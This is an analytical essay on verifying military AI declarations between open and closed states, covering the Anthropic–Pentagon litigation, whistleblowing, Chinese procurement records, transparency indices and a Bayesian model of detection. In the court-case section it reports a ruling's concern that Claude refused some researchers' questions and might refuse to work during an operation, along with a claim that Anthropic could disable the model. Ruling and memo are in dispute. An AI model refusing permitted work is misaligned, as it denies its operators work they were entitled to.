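Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, with a six-month phase-out for some. Hegseth announced that military contractors could no longer do business with the company. The company was formally designated a supply chain risk on 3 March. Six days later, Anthropic sued in two courts under two laws.

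The case in California forced the government to produce the papers behind its decision, including the emails between Amodei and Under Secretary Emil Michael and a four-page memorandum in which Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during military operations. Anthropic responded with evidence that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and the government offered no rebuttal. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. Within six months, a court had publicly tested an official claim about a military AI system and the government had largely abandoned it, which is what a treaty partner would want to happen to a false declaration.

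Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* (2026) reports that Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the ban in March. In August she ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. She noted that Michael had emailed Amodei "we are very close here" the day after the designation.

On 25 September, the appeals court in Washington then reached the opposite result under a separate supply chain law, upholding the Pentagon's exclusion of the company, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that this law did not require a hostile motive. The judges thought it reasonable to fear that Claude might refuse to work during an operation and cause deaths.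 They noted that Claude had declined to answer some questions from researchers at one agency and that Anthropic had objected to a possible operation.

Lin's account of what appear to be the same two incidents is quite different. In hers, the refusals happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial model, and Anthropic helped to resolve them. Amodei had also told the Pentagon that his company did not object to the operation. A foreign analyst who reads both rulings learns many facts, but also finds two official views of how far the Pentagon could rely on the model.

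The case is still open. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, as Foretek reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

The court papers also show that a supplier may know little about how its model is used. Anthropic cannot see the military's prompts and has no technical means of enforcing its usage policy. Cloud companies and the Pentagon test each new model before the military may use it, but Anthropic neither runs nor supervises those tests. Its staff could reveal what the contract allows and what the model can generally do. They might also hear about particular uses from other businesses, as an Anthropic executive apparently did before questioning a software vendor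 about the use of Claude in an operation.

According to press reports that Anthropic submitted to the court, the NSA had begun deploying Mythos, a newer Anthropic model with advanced cyber capabilities. GAO's October 2026 survey did not include the NSA, so in this case outsiders got a lead from newspapers rather than auditors.

Other suppliers may now be less willing to argue with the Pentagon in public. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes a filing in which seventeen former national security officials made the related argument that companies could not promise to develop AI safely if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked might lead to such a designation. If suppliers accept "all lawful uses" without complaint, reporters and judges will have fewer disputes to examine.

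### What information laws produce

The US Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from a federal agency and sue if it refuses. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a Washington research and campaign group, used the act to seek records from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created in August 2018 to advise on AI and defence. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, chaired the commission, which met in private. The government argued that the act did not apply to the commission.

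The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) sued the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in September 2019. In December, Judge Trevor McFadden ruled that the commission was an agency under the Freedom of Information Act. In June 2020 he ruled that it also had to obey a law requiring advisory committees to open their meetings and papers to the public. The commission began holding meetings online and released documents, including a presentation on China's technology sector. By then it had less than a year left before its final report.

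This was a victory over official secrecy, but the commission only gave advice and ran no military models. The act exempts properly classified information. An agency can also refuse to confirm or deny that a record exists, as the CIA did in the 1970s when a journalist asked about the Glomar Explorer, a ship it had used to raise a sunken Soviet submarine. The NSA would probably give the same answer to a request for a hacking model's test results.

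U.S. intelligence agencies may not release records under the Freedom of Information Act to a foreign government or its representatives. The ban protects little in practice, because embassy staff can read whatever an American requester posts online.

### The study of 30 whistleblowers

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines what leads insiders to speak out. Beri and Baker drew the cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one from the Government Accountability Project, a Washington group, and the other from Wikipedia. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. Six concern intelligence, and the NSA appears three times.

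At least 90% of the 30 whistleblowers worked for the organization they exposed, most of them as mid-level employees or executives. At least 87% seemed to have some moral motive, and at least a third also bore a grudge. Half first reported the problem internally, but at least 83% eventually took it outside. This suggests that a government that ignores complaints from its own staff makes a leak more likely. More than half of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation.

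Nineteen cases involved continuing wrongdoing with a known end date. Their median duration was three years, but a quarter lasted eight years or more, including one of 26 years and one of 38. These figures measure how long the wrongdoing lasted, which is not quite the same as how long it took to be exposed.

Beri and Baker acknowledge that their sample includes only famous cases in which the whistleblower succeeded. It would omit someone who complained to a supervisor and gave up, or an engineer in a closed state whose arrest went unreported. Of the 30 cases, 73% took place in the United States, which they attribute mainly to the lists they used. The sample therefore cannot show what share of secret programs leak, or how much more often they leak in America than in China.

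### Programs that stay hidden

The NSA's collection of telephone records shows how long a free press can miss a very large program. President George W. Bush authorized it in October 2001. The agency gathered data on who called whom, when and for how long, covering millions of Americans with no connection to terrorism. Phone company staff, NSA analysts, some members of Congress and more than a dozen judges of a secret court knew about it. The public first saw documentary proof in June 2013, when the Guardian published a court order that Snowden had leaked.

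There had been partial leaks. Thomas Tamm, a Justice Department lawyer who is also in Beri and Baker's sample, told the New York Times about a related warrantless eavesdropping program. The Times held the story for about a year, partly at the government's request, and printed it in December 2005. In May 2006 USA Today reported that the NSA was collecting the phone records of tens of millions of Americans. Two of the three companies it named denied taking part, and USA Today later said it could not confirm their role. The government did not confirm any of the report.

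Mark Klein, a retired AT&T technician, also came forward, with documents about a room in San Francisco where the company copied internet traffic for the NSA. Customers sued AT&T, but in 2008 Congress gave the phone companies immunity, and a judge dismissed the case. By 2009 an insider, reporters, a supplier's technician and a court had all been involved, but the phone records program was still officially secret. USA Today's 2006 report on the program was right, but a foreign government would have had to weigh that one report against corporate denials and official silence.

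| What was hidden | Start | Public exposure | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's part in Maven | Maven began in April 2017; Google joined later | March 2018 | Under 11 months |
| How Israel used Lavender | Unclear; in use during the war that began in October 2023 | April 2024 | Up to 6 months into the war, possibly longer overall |
| The military's terms for Claude | 2024 | Early 2026 | One to two years |
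| US bulk collection of phone records | October 2001 | May 2006 (disputed), June 2013 (proved) | 4½ years to the first report, nearly 12 to proof |

The three AI cases make exposure look faster than it is, because military use of large language models is too recent for any program to have stayed secret for ten years before being exposed. A secret program that began in 2024 and leaks in 2036 would be missing from the table.

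The average delay before exposure also leaves out programs that never leak. Suppose an agency runs ten secret AI programs, and reporters expose two of them after three years. The average delay is three years, and it would still be three years if the agency had 800 other programs that nobody outside had heard of. To calculate what share of secret programs become public, one would need to know how many exist.

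A program with a 10% chance of exposure each year has about a 35% chance of staying hidden for ten years. At 5% a year, the chance of staying hidden rises to about 60%. Nobody knows which annual rate is closer to the truth for a classified model. The risk presumably grows with the number of people involved, and a small team adapting a downloaded model on its own servers needs far fewer people than a scheme that depended on the phone companies.

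A lack of leaks is weak evidence that a government has no hidden AI program. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 50% chance that such a program exists, and that if it does, it has a 10% chance of being exposed each year. After three years without a leak, the rival should lower its estimate to about 42%.

### Prosecutions and press passes

Governments can also deter leaks by punishing leakers. The US Espionage Act of 1917 makes it a crime to give national defence information to people not entitled to it, and courts have not let leakers argue in their defence that the public needed to know. Chelsea Manning, an army analyst who gave WikiLeaks hundreds of thousands of documents, received a 35-year sentence in 2013, which President Obama commuted in 2017. Reality Winner, an NSA contractor, got more than five years in 2018 for sending one report to a news site. Beri and Baker count both among the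 four people in their sample who tried to stay anonymous. The other two were Tamm, whom prosecutors never charged, and the source of the Panama Papers.

The Google employees who talked about Maven probably risked their jobs more than their freedom, because they were discussing a business relationship. Someone who leaked a classified model's test results could expect prison. Leaks may therefore be most common where the information is least dangerous. Lavender is an exception, because details of it leaked even though Israel also punishes leakers and has a military censor who can block reports on security matters.

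In October 2025 the Pentagon also told reporters with building passes to accept new restrictions. Under these rules, it could treat a journalist who sought unauthorized information, even if unclassified, as a security risk and withdraw the pass. Nearly all the large American news organizations refused, including Fox News, where Hegseth used to work, and their reporters handed in their passes. The New York Times sued in December.

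Reporters who lose their Pentagon passes can no longer run into officials in the corridor, but sources can still send them encrypted messages. Within about three months, reporters were describing private talks between the Pentagon and Anthropic, citing "people familiar with the matter". Those people may have worked for Anthropic, so the coverage does not show that Pentagon officials speak to the press as freely as they did before.

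## What closed states reveal despite secrecy

China has no independent auditor of its armed forces, and no Chinese court would order a general to hand over his emails. Still, the Chinese military publishes a good deal about its AI online in notices to potential suppliers. Outsiders have learned more from leaked files in both China and Russia.

### What the Chinese military asked for

*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposal that China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), published in 2023 and 2024. A request for proposal describes something a buyer wants and invites companies to bid. All three authors work at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research institute at Georgetown University in Washington.

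The researchers started with a larger collection of PLA procurement documents. They selected the relevant ones using keywords and OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, which compared each document with a fixed definition. The definition covered anything that "may involve" AI-enabled systems, including autonomous vehicles, specialized chips and data labelling, but excluded medical systems. The same model translated the requests, and the researchers checked part of its work by hand. They then read a large share of the documents themselves to find those on command, communications, cyber operations, intelligence and targeting.

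The figure of 9,000 is generous. It includes virtual reality platforms and factory robots, and because it covers both statements of intent and tenders, a single purchase may have produced more than one document. The authors did not count the requests for each military use, because some were too vague and others mixed several uses.

Some requests were very specific. One was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others were for software to predict social unrest from news and social media, tools to make and detect deepfakes, ways to find American ships and submarines, and a defensive platform that lures intruders to decoy systems and traces them back to their origin.

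Another request was about testing the strength of encryption methods. It mentioned MISTY, probably the cipher that Japan's government used from 2003 to 2013. Probasco and colleagues take this as a hint that the PLA wants to read old intercepted messages as well as new ones, though they note that the same tests could help protect Chinese networks.

Most of the requests had small budgets, and many set deadlines of three to six months, which suggests experiments more than finished systems. The collection contains no classified documents, and the authors found no requests for major weapons systems. A request shows only what a unit wanted, not whether a company delivered anything that worked or whether the troops ever used it.

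### Named models and chips

McFaul and Bresnick, two of the same authors, gave further examples in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, published in April 2026 as a committee of the US House of Representatives prepared to discuss limits on chip exports. The paper argues for such limits, so they had a reason to pick striking cases, but the cases are still informative.

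In March 2025 a military unit in Anhui Province advertised for a cyber range, a practice network for rehearsing attack and defence. The range had to work with DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI model, and offer "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". Two months later a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, whose sale to China the United States restricts. The laboratory wanted them for electromagnetic and infrared modelling with two language models, DeepSeek-70B and Alibaba's Qwen-32B. In July 2024 another unit had asked for ten million core-hours of supercomputer time and required that the supplier also be able to provide Nvidia processors.

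These notices are more precise about models and their suppliers, the third item of the example declaration, than anything GAO published about its ten Pentagon projects. They also cover hardware too small for satellites to find, since sixteen H100 chips fit into two ordinary servers.

The Anhui notice concerns activity close to what the example ban on destructive cyberattacks would prohibit. It doesn't prove a violation, because defenders train on cyber ranges too, but it would entitle another party to ask why a Chinese declaration omitted the unit. China would find it hard to dismiss the question as hostile gossip, since its own military wrote the notice. The examples reveal nothing about the results of safety tests, the fifth item.

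The United States also publishes what its military wants. Probasco and colleagues cite an April 2025 US Navy notice that invited small companies to develop a "virtual agent" for combining data. Foreign analysts studying the United States can read audits, hearings and court rulings as well as tenders, but those studying China have to rely much more on tenders.

### Who won the contracts

An award notice reveals more than a request because it records that the army chose a supplier. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, gathered 2,857 AI-related award notices from the same two years. The notices name 3,789 bidders and 1,560 winners.

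State-owned companies and research institutes with old military ties took eleven of the top fifteen places among contract winners. The electronics group CETC, the aerospace group CASC and the arms maker NORINCO won the most among state companies. But of the 338 organizations that had won at least two contracts, nearly three-quarters were companies that reported no state ownership. Two-thirds of these companies were founded after 2010. Some of them probably have unreported ties to the state, as the researchers acknowledge.

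The 2,090 notices that gave a value totaled $535.5 million, or about $256,000 each on average. Spread over two years, that is roughly 0.1% of China's annual military spending, based on a 2020 estimate of $245 billion. Either the PLA spends very little on AI or, much more likely, most of the money goes through channels that outsiders cannot see.

The notices may show that buying is growing. McFaul and colleagues counted 1,039 awards from May to December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024, a rise of about 20%, though they report 16%. They lacked a set of contracts from early 2023 and are cautious about the trend. The rise could also come from a change in what the PLA chose to publish.

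China may have planted a few of these documents to mislead foreigners. But faking thousands of them would also have misled the Chinese companies that spent money on bids, and the army needs those companies.

### Why the army has to advertise

China's big defence groups have struggled to develop AI and related technologies, according to Probasco and colleagues. McFaul and Bresnick believe that the country's most capable models come from commercial laboratories rather than the government. The military therefore has to reach companies that have never sold it anything. A young software firm has no contacts in the navy and perhaps no security clearance, so the navy cannot easily describe its needs to the firm in private. If the navy asks only the firms it already knows, it gets only their prices and ideas.

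China's army can limit what its purchasing reveals. Transparency International's *China Country Brief* (2022) describes two military purchasing websites. Anyone can see tenders and results on the site for goods other than weapons, but only bidders can see specifications and results on the weapons site. The army buys most weapons without competition, and the public first sees them in a press release or a parade. In one tender from April 2022, the army wrote "XX" in place of the type of foreign weapon it wanted to study.

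McFaul and colleagues explain that companies that do well on public contracts may gain access to invitation-only ones. Public records are therefore likely to stop just as a successful experiment becomes a serious program. A rival may learn in 2024 that a unit paid a start-up for a prototype and never hear that the whole navy adopted it two years later.

Free models make tenders an even weaker source. Any army can download DeepSeek's models, and a unit with good engineers can install one and connect it to its data without publishing anything. Tenders may still appear when a unit lacks skilled staff and must hire someone to do this work.

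### How the source can close

The requests that Probasco and colleagues studied are sensitive and no longer online, so the researchers quote from them without identifying individual documents. They invite readers with questions to contact them, but a reader who doubts a translation cannot look up the original. GAO's readers can at least check its public reports against one another.

The PLA has not stopped publishing, however. McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of requests for American-designed AI hardware dated between 2023 and 2026.

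Other Chinese sources had begun to close earlier. Brussee and von Carnap (2024) recorded the changes in *The Increasing Challenge of Obtaining Information from Xi's China*, written for MERICS, a Berlin research institute that studies China. Several of the changes affect databases that an analyst would use to find out more about a named military supplier.

| Source | What it could add | Restriction |
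|---|---|---|
| CNKI, an academic database | Who is researching military uses of AI | Partly suspended for foreign subscribers |
| Qichacha and Tianyancha, company databases | Who owns a supplier | Closed to foreign users |
| WIND, a financial data service | How a supplier is doing | Foreign access cut from 2022 |
| China Judgements Online | Lawsuits that involve a supplier | 63% fewer judgments published in 2022 than in 2020 |
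| Science ministry's grant announcements | Who started a project and what it cost | Both details missing after 2019 |

Brussee and von Carnap also found a way to measure how much the government withholds. Chinese policy documents carry serial numbers, so if numbers 5 and 7 are public and number 6 is not, outsiders can tell that a document is missing. By this method, the State Council, China's cabinet, published 88% of its documents in 2015 and 68% in 2022. The science ministry kept its whole five-year plan for technology secret. Outsiders could apply the same method to any numbered series, including tenders, as long as officials keep numbering the documents in order.

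Much of the lost information disappeared for ordinary technical reasons. Of 3,863 links to official documents from 2021, 22% no longer worked by July 2023, mostly because websites had changed or would not load. In about 2% of cases, the site still worked but the document was gone. Only 3% of 517 government websites deliberately blocked foreign visitors, and about half of those belonged to Anhui. Information about laws and daily life remained fairly open because citizens and businesses need it.

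These figures end in 2022 and 2023. The PLA published most of the AI requests in the CSET study later, so the general tightening did not cut off one of the most useful sources on its AI. The government may have been slower to notice tenders than academic papers.

Foreign research may have caused some of the restrictions. On its website, CSET relays a Wall Street Journal report that American think-tank studies had alarmed Beijing and helped prompt the limits on foreign access to databases. The Journal mentioned CSET, which had used CNKI and had just been notified of changes to its access. The account is plausible, although CSET has no reason to play down its own effect on a foreign government. Brussee and von Carnap also give other reasons, including privacy rules and worry over foreign claims about human rights in Xinjiang.

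If the account is right, publishing a discovery can destroy the source it came from. Each time a government checking China's declaration against tenders found a discrepancy, it would have to choose between staying quiet so it could keep reading the tenders and complaining at the risk of losing access to them.

### Leaked files, defectors and internal audits

Documents also leak from closed states. In February 2024 someone posted more than 500 files from i-Soon, a Shanghai hacking contractor, on the code-sharing site GitHub. They included contracts, sales brochures and chats in which staff complained about their pay. i-Soon's customers included Chinese police forces, the Ministry of State Security and the PLA, and the files listed foreign government networks that the company claimed to have entered. A year later American prosecutors charged eight i-Soon employees and two Chinese police officers.

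Like Google in 2018, i-Soon was a private supplier with unhappy staff. But nobody has publicly identified the person who posted the files, so reporters could not ask them what was missing. The files also contain much more information about the business of hacking than about any AI model.

In November 2019 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published leaked secret papers from Xinjiang, where China detained large numbers of Uyghurs. Some described the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, software that combines data on residents and flags people for Chinese police to investigate. According to one bulletin, it flagged about 24,000 people in southern Xinjiang in a single week of June 2017, and officials sent more than 15,000 of them to re-education camps. China called the papers fabrications. Human Rights Watch had separately obtained the phone app that officers used with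 the system and reverse-engineered it to see which behaviour it treated as suspicious.

These documents reveal as much about permitted uses as Israeli officers told reporters about Lavender, and they are official papers rather than anonymous interviews. But an app on thousands of police phones is much harder to protect than a model on one laboratory's network. The papers also reached the public more than two years after the events in the bulletin, and no Chinese newspaper could follow them up.

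Defectors can reveal a whole program at once, as the scientist Vladimir Pasechnik did for the Soviet biological weapons program in 1989. But treaty partners can't count on one, and the government that receives a defector may keep the information secret for years. Recruited agents are vulnerable. The New York Times reported in 2017 that China had killed or imprisoned 18 to 20 of the CIA's sources between 2010 and 2012.

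The Central Military Commission, the Communist Party body that commands China's armed forces, audits them through its own office, which has been more active since 2012. According to Transparency International, an anti-corruption group, the office publishes no full reports and answers to no one outside the commission. Chinese citizens may ask for government information under rules in force since 2008, but Brussee and von Carnap note that the rules do not cover party bodies.

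Outsiders mostly learn the results of an investigation when someone loses his job. In July 2023 the PLA's equipment department asked the public for tips about corrupt purchasing since October 2017. In June 2024 the party expelled Li Shangfu, who had run that department before becoming defence minister, and accused him of taking and paying bribes. The announcement did not identify the equipment involved. A foreign analyst could conclude that some Chinese weapons might not work as claimed, but could not tell which ones. China's leaders may not have known either, so a Chinese declaration, like an American one, could be false by mistake.

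### Russia

Russia has hidden more of its military purchasing since late 2017, when the government let the defence ministry and the main intelligence services use closed tenders to protect suppliers from American sanctions. Large parts of the federal budget are also secret.

Documents have also leaked from a Russian contractor. In March 2023 the Guardian, Der Spiegel and other outlets reported on thousands of pages from NTC Vulkan, a Moscow software company that worked for Russia's military and intelligence services. The source, who was angry about the war in Ukraine, had contacted a German reporter soon after Russia's full-scale invasion. One project was a system for training operators to attack the computers that control railways, airports and ports, which an agreement like the example ban would aim to prevent. The papers did not show whether anyone had used Vulkan's tools in a real operation.

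Corruption in Russia makes it possible to identify people whose names no freedom of information law would release. Brokers sell phone, travel and passport records that they get from officials and company staff. In December 2020, the investigative group Bellingcat and its partners used such records to identify the security officers who had followed the opposition leader Alexei Navalny before his poisoning. Someone might use the same method to find out who visits a secret AI laboratory, but not what its model can do.

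The war also lets Ukraine recover Russian equipment. Ukraine's military intelligence service reported in June 2025 that a Russian drone, the V2U, used an Nvidia computing module and could find and choose targets by itself. Ukraine has an interest in showing that Western chips reach Russia, but it had recovered hardware to examine. Outsiders have no comparable source on China, which has not fought a major war since 1979.

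### What the Chinese military reads about others

Chinese analysts systematically use openly available Western information. In *Private Eyes*, Haver (2023) identified 50 projects between January 2019 and January 2023 in which Chinese military bodies and defence companies sought open-source intelligence, which is drawn from material anyone can obtain. The buyers included the army, navy, air force and the Joint Staff Department, which helps run operations.

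Chinese military buyers wanted to know about American and German tanks, how the US Marine Corps fights, foreign drones, and foreign research on AI and hypersonic weapons. Some bought finished studies from private Chinese firms, and others bought databases, satellite images or foreign documents. In a September 2020 tender, a body linked to the Academy of Military Science complained that its analysts still collected and translated text from foreign websites by hand, and it sought software to do both. Some of the AI requests in the CSET study are for similar tools on a larger scale, which would search the web and predict events.

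Haver concludes that China "very likely" has an advantage because Western militaries face a closed information environment. Her employer, Recorded Future, sells this kind of intelligence and stands to gain if Western governments think they are falling behind. She built the data set partly with the company's product, but she lists the 50 projects in an appendix, so readers can judge the purchases separately from her conclusion.

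Haver's count of fifty projects in four years does not measure an advantage, because she has no matching count of what other countries buy about China. She found the projects in published Chinese records, and PLA writers worry that published material reveals too much. In 2020 an official in the army's news service warned that foreign agencies were learning secrets from Chinese media, for instance from unedited pictures of equipment.

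The language barrier used to protect Chinese documents from casual foreign readers more than it protected American ones, because many more Chinese officers read English than American officers read Chinese. It now offers little protection against anyone who can collect the documents before they disappear, because AI can translate them. The CSET researchers translated thousands of requests with a small commercial model.

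Haver reports that the PLA buys information on Western equipment, exercises, doctrine and published research. These subjects are easy to learn about, and none is as closely guarded as the test results of a classified American model.

### Comparing countries by score

Two international surveys measure parts of this difference, though neither measures secrecy about AI. Transparency International's *Government Defence Integrity Index 2020* scores countries from 0 to 100 on how well they control the risk of corruption in their defence sectors. Its criteria include outside audits, parliamentary scrutiny and published budgets. The next edition began in March 2026 with 17 countries in sub-Saharan Africa (Clamadieu, Ofori-Mensah and colleagues, *High stakes and weak safeguards*, 2026), so the 2020 edition is still the useful one for the countries discussed here.

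The Open Budget Survey grades how much a government publishes about its whole budget, also out of 100. A score of 61 or more means it publishes enough. The table combines the defence index with figures from the International Budget Partnership's *Open Budget Survey 2023 Rankings Charts* (2024).

| Country | Defence index, overall | Defence index, finances | Budget transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
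| New Zealand | 85 | 89 | 87 |
| Germany | 70 | 81 | 76 |
| Japan | 60 | 79 | 63 |
| United States | 55 | 59 | 69 |
| France | 50 | 61 | 74 |
| Russia | 36 | 39 | 66 |
| Mexico | 30 | 36 | 80 |
| China | 28 | 14 | 20 |

China scores poorly on the questions most relevant to a declaration. Transparency International gave it zero for outside audits of defence, audits of secret programs, oversight of the intelligence services and public access to defence information. It scored 42 for internal audit, which is consistent with a military that audits itself and keeps the findings secret. On corruption controls during military operations, though, China scored 19 and the United States 18.

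China's score changed little in the International Budget Partnership's *Open Budget Survey 2025*. BusinessWorld reports that China scored 19 and the Philippines 76. Ukraine scored 65 more than three years into a full-scale invasion, so even a government at war can publish a fairly complete budget.

Budget scores can be a poor guide to military secrecy. Russia's score is only three points below that of the United States, although much of Russia's military spending is secret. The survey rewards governments for publishing the right documents on time, which Russia's finance ministry does reasonably well. The score doesn't show what Russia's military intelligence service spends on AI.

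Democracies also differ widely from one another. New Zealand scores 55 points higher than Mexico on the defence index, twice the gap between the United States and China. Britain, at 76, scores 21 points higher than the United States, even though American auditors have published much more about military AI. Mexico scores 60 points higher than China on its budget but only two points higher on defence, so a democracy can disclose most of its spending to its citizens and still let its armed forces escape scrutiny.

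## Why identical declarations can give unequal assurance

Suppose the United States and China each fill in the example declaration, listing ten programs and stating that there are no others. American officials might complain that others could detect a false statement by them more easily, because more outside evidence exists about the United States. Chinese officials might complain that they had revealed more, because so little about their programs was public before. Both complaints could be correct, because how easily a false declaration can be detected is a separate question from how much new information a declaration reveals.

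### Three meanings of "unequal"

The other side can learn more from one state's declaration than from another's, even when the two are identical. GAO has already reported publicly that the US Navy is putting automatic target recognition on uncrewed boats, so listing this in a US declaration would add nothing. The equivalent Chinese entry might be entirely new. If both states tell the truth, others will probably learn more from the closed state's declaration.

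Identical declarations can also give unequal assurance because cheating is easier to catch in some states than in others. An American official who leaves a program out of a declaration has to worry about treaty inspectors, foreign spies and the program's own engineers, who might talk to a reporter. A Chinese official has less to fear from the engineers. The greater risk of exposure makes it harder for an open state to cheat, but it also gives others better reason to believe an open state that is honest.

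Finally, the states may differ in how much security they give up by declaring. A rival could learn a great deal about a logistics program without harming its owner, but might be able to target a secret data centre with a missile after learning only its address.

### How much suspicion remains

The chance that a state is hiding something after a clean declaration depends on three numbers. Let p be another government's estimate, before it sees any evidence, of the chance that the state has a program it will not declare. Let q be the chance that outside evidence would reveal such a program, and d the chance that treaty checks would. If the state submits its declaration and nothing contradicts it, the remaining chance of a hidden program is:

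p(1−q)(1−d) / [p(1−q)(1−d) + (1−p)]

The numerator is the chance that a hidden program exists and escapes both kinds of detection. The denominator adds the chance that there is no such program. The formula follows from Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of evidence. Researchers on nuclear treaties use the same approach. *Evaluating Arms Control Treaty Monitoring System Confidence*, for example, combines the inspecting side's prior trust with the characteristics of the monitoring equipment.

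The following values are invented for illustration. Let p and d each be 0.2 for both states, and let q be 0.6 for the open state and 0.15 for the closed one.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 open states, 200 have a hidden program. Outside evidence exposes 120 of the programs, and treaty checks catch 16 of the remaining 80. The other 64 violators keep a clean record, as do the 800 honest states, so about 7% of the states with clean records are violators. In a group of 1,000 closed states, also with 200 hidden programs, outside evidence exposes only 30, and treaty checks catch 34 of the remaining 170. The other 136 violators make up about 15% of the states with clean records.

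To bring the closed state down to 7%, treaty checks there would have to catch about 62% of hidden programs instead of 20%. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) cites a higher target for nuclear inspectors, about 90% for detecting significant diversions of nuclear material, from International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) standards. But inspectors can weigh uranium, and they have no comparable way to notice that someone has copied a model. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) catalogs 28 possible ways to check limits on AI research, in four groups. One group targets covert projects, and the others cover declared organizations, declared chips and the wider spread of the technology.

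A q of 0.6 is probably too high for the open state's classified models, about which audits and leaks have revealed little. Even at a 10% chance of exposure each year, the cumulative chance would take nearly nine years to reach 60%. If q is only 0.3, the open state's figure rises to about 12%, and the gap between the states shrinks from about seven percentage points to two. Treaty checks in the closed state would then need to catch about 34% of hidden programs to give equal assurance.

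| | Open state, q = 0.6 | Open state, q = 0.3 | Closed state, q = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicion at the start | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| After clean outside evidence | 9% | 15% | 18% |
| After clean treaty checks as well | 7% | 12% | 15% |
| Total chance of catching a hidden program | 68% | 44% | 32% |

The agreement's own checks lower suspicion of the closed state by three percentage points and of the open state by less than two. Others already had good reason to believe the open state, so the checks add less assurance about it.

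The closed state's q could also be higher than 0.15 for some subjects. On 14 January 1960 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev declared that his armed forces had 3,623,000 members. American intelligence agencies compared this figure with their own evidence and concluded in *Strength of the Armed Forces of the USSR* that he was substantially correct. But an army of that size leaves traces in far more places than a model on a laboratory's servers does.

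### What happens when the assumptions fail

The formula assumes that outside evidence and treaty checks are independent, so that inspectors are as likely to find a program that reporters have missed as one they have found. In practice, both groups are much more likely to find a site with hundreds of staff than a small team with a downloaded model. Inspectors would then spend much of their time confirming what the press had already reported, and more suspicion would remain about both states than the formula predicts.

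Outside evidence can also help the inspectors. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023), inspectors looking for secret nuclear facilities investigate suspect sites after receiving tips from national intelligence agencies. For AI, the tip might come from a former employee. A closed state that prevents leaks would therefore weaken the treaty checks too, so giving both states the same d was generous to the closed one.

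Even 0.2 may be too high if inspectors visit only declared sites. Baker describes an earlier system of nuclear inspections that concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Iraq nearly developed a nuclear weapon despite those inspections. The stronger system that followed has no known major failures, though an undiscovered program would not appear in that record.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that a verification system is roughly as good as its weakest part, because a rational cheat takes the route with the lowest chance of detection. An American government that wanted to break the example ban would run the program in an intelligence agency with a small staff and no outside supplier, rather than in an office that answers GAO's surveys. This is another reason to take the lower value of q seriously.

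The formula also assumes that nobody accuses an honest state. But sources misunderstand what they see, and agencies make mistakes in their own lists, as American civilian agencies did with their AI inventories. If one honest state in ten faces a false accusation and q is 0.6, the figures for clean records rise by only about a percentage point. Accusations, however, would be right about 63% of the time against the open state and only 44% against the closed one. A free press probably produces more false accusations as well as more true ones, which would reduce the open state's advantage.

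The value of p can also differ between the two states, and it can change. Weissenberger, in *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner* (1991), divided possible treaty partners into those who will comply regardless, those who will cheat regardless and those whom the risk of detection can deter. Better detection would lead the third group to comply, so an open state with a high q might also warrant a lower p. Wittman, in *Arms Control Verification and Other Games Involving Imperfect Detection* (1989), likewise treated the likelihood of cheating as dependent on the ability to detect it.

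A fairly low chance of detection may be enough to deter cheating. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models agreements to restrain AI development, and in one of its examples, a 32% chance of catching a secret advance in time makes cheating worth no more than cooperating. The closed state's total in the table is also 32%. But in that example the average wait for a finding is about 31 months, and 68% of attempts would still succeed. A government that gains more from cheating than the example assumes, or that likes taking risks, would not be deterred.

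### The transparency-security trade-off

Stronger treaty checks could in principle make up for weak outside evidence in a closed state. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why that state might refuse such checks. In their model, one of two rivals may secretly build weapons. That state can stay closed, leaving its rival to rely on spies and satellites, or open itself to monitoring. Opening up makes cheating easier to detect, but it may also help the rival in a war or an arms race.

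Under any deal, monitoring must be strong enough that secretly arming is not worth the risk. But it must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would do better to attack, or to build weapons of its own, than to keep the agreement. No deal is possible if deterring cheating takes more monitoring than the host can safely allow.

States can avoid the problem when their own intelligence is good enough. The interwar naval treaties had no inspections, because a battleship took years to build and spies could easily see it in the shipyard. SALT later relied on satellites instead of inspections. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF) needed inspectors because the missiles it covered were small and moved on trucks.

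In the model, if monitoring revealed nothing useful to an enemy, the two states could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat, because the host would lose nothing by accepting more inspectors. Fear of cheating alone therefore cannot explain why arms control fails. This result assumes that enough access would eventually make detection certain, which is easier to believe of missile factories than of software that fits on a portable drive. The model also leaves out false alarms. Coe and Vaynman acknowledge that frequent ones would make a deal harder to sustain, since an honest state might be punished anyway.

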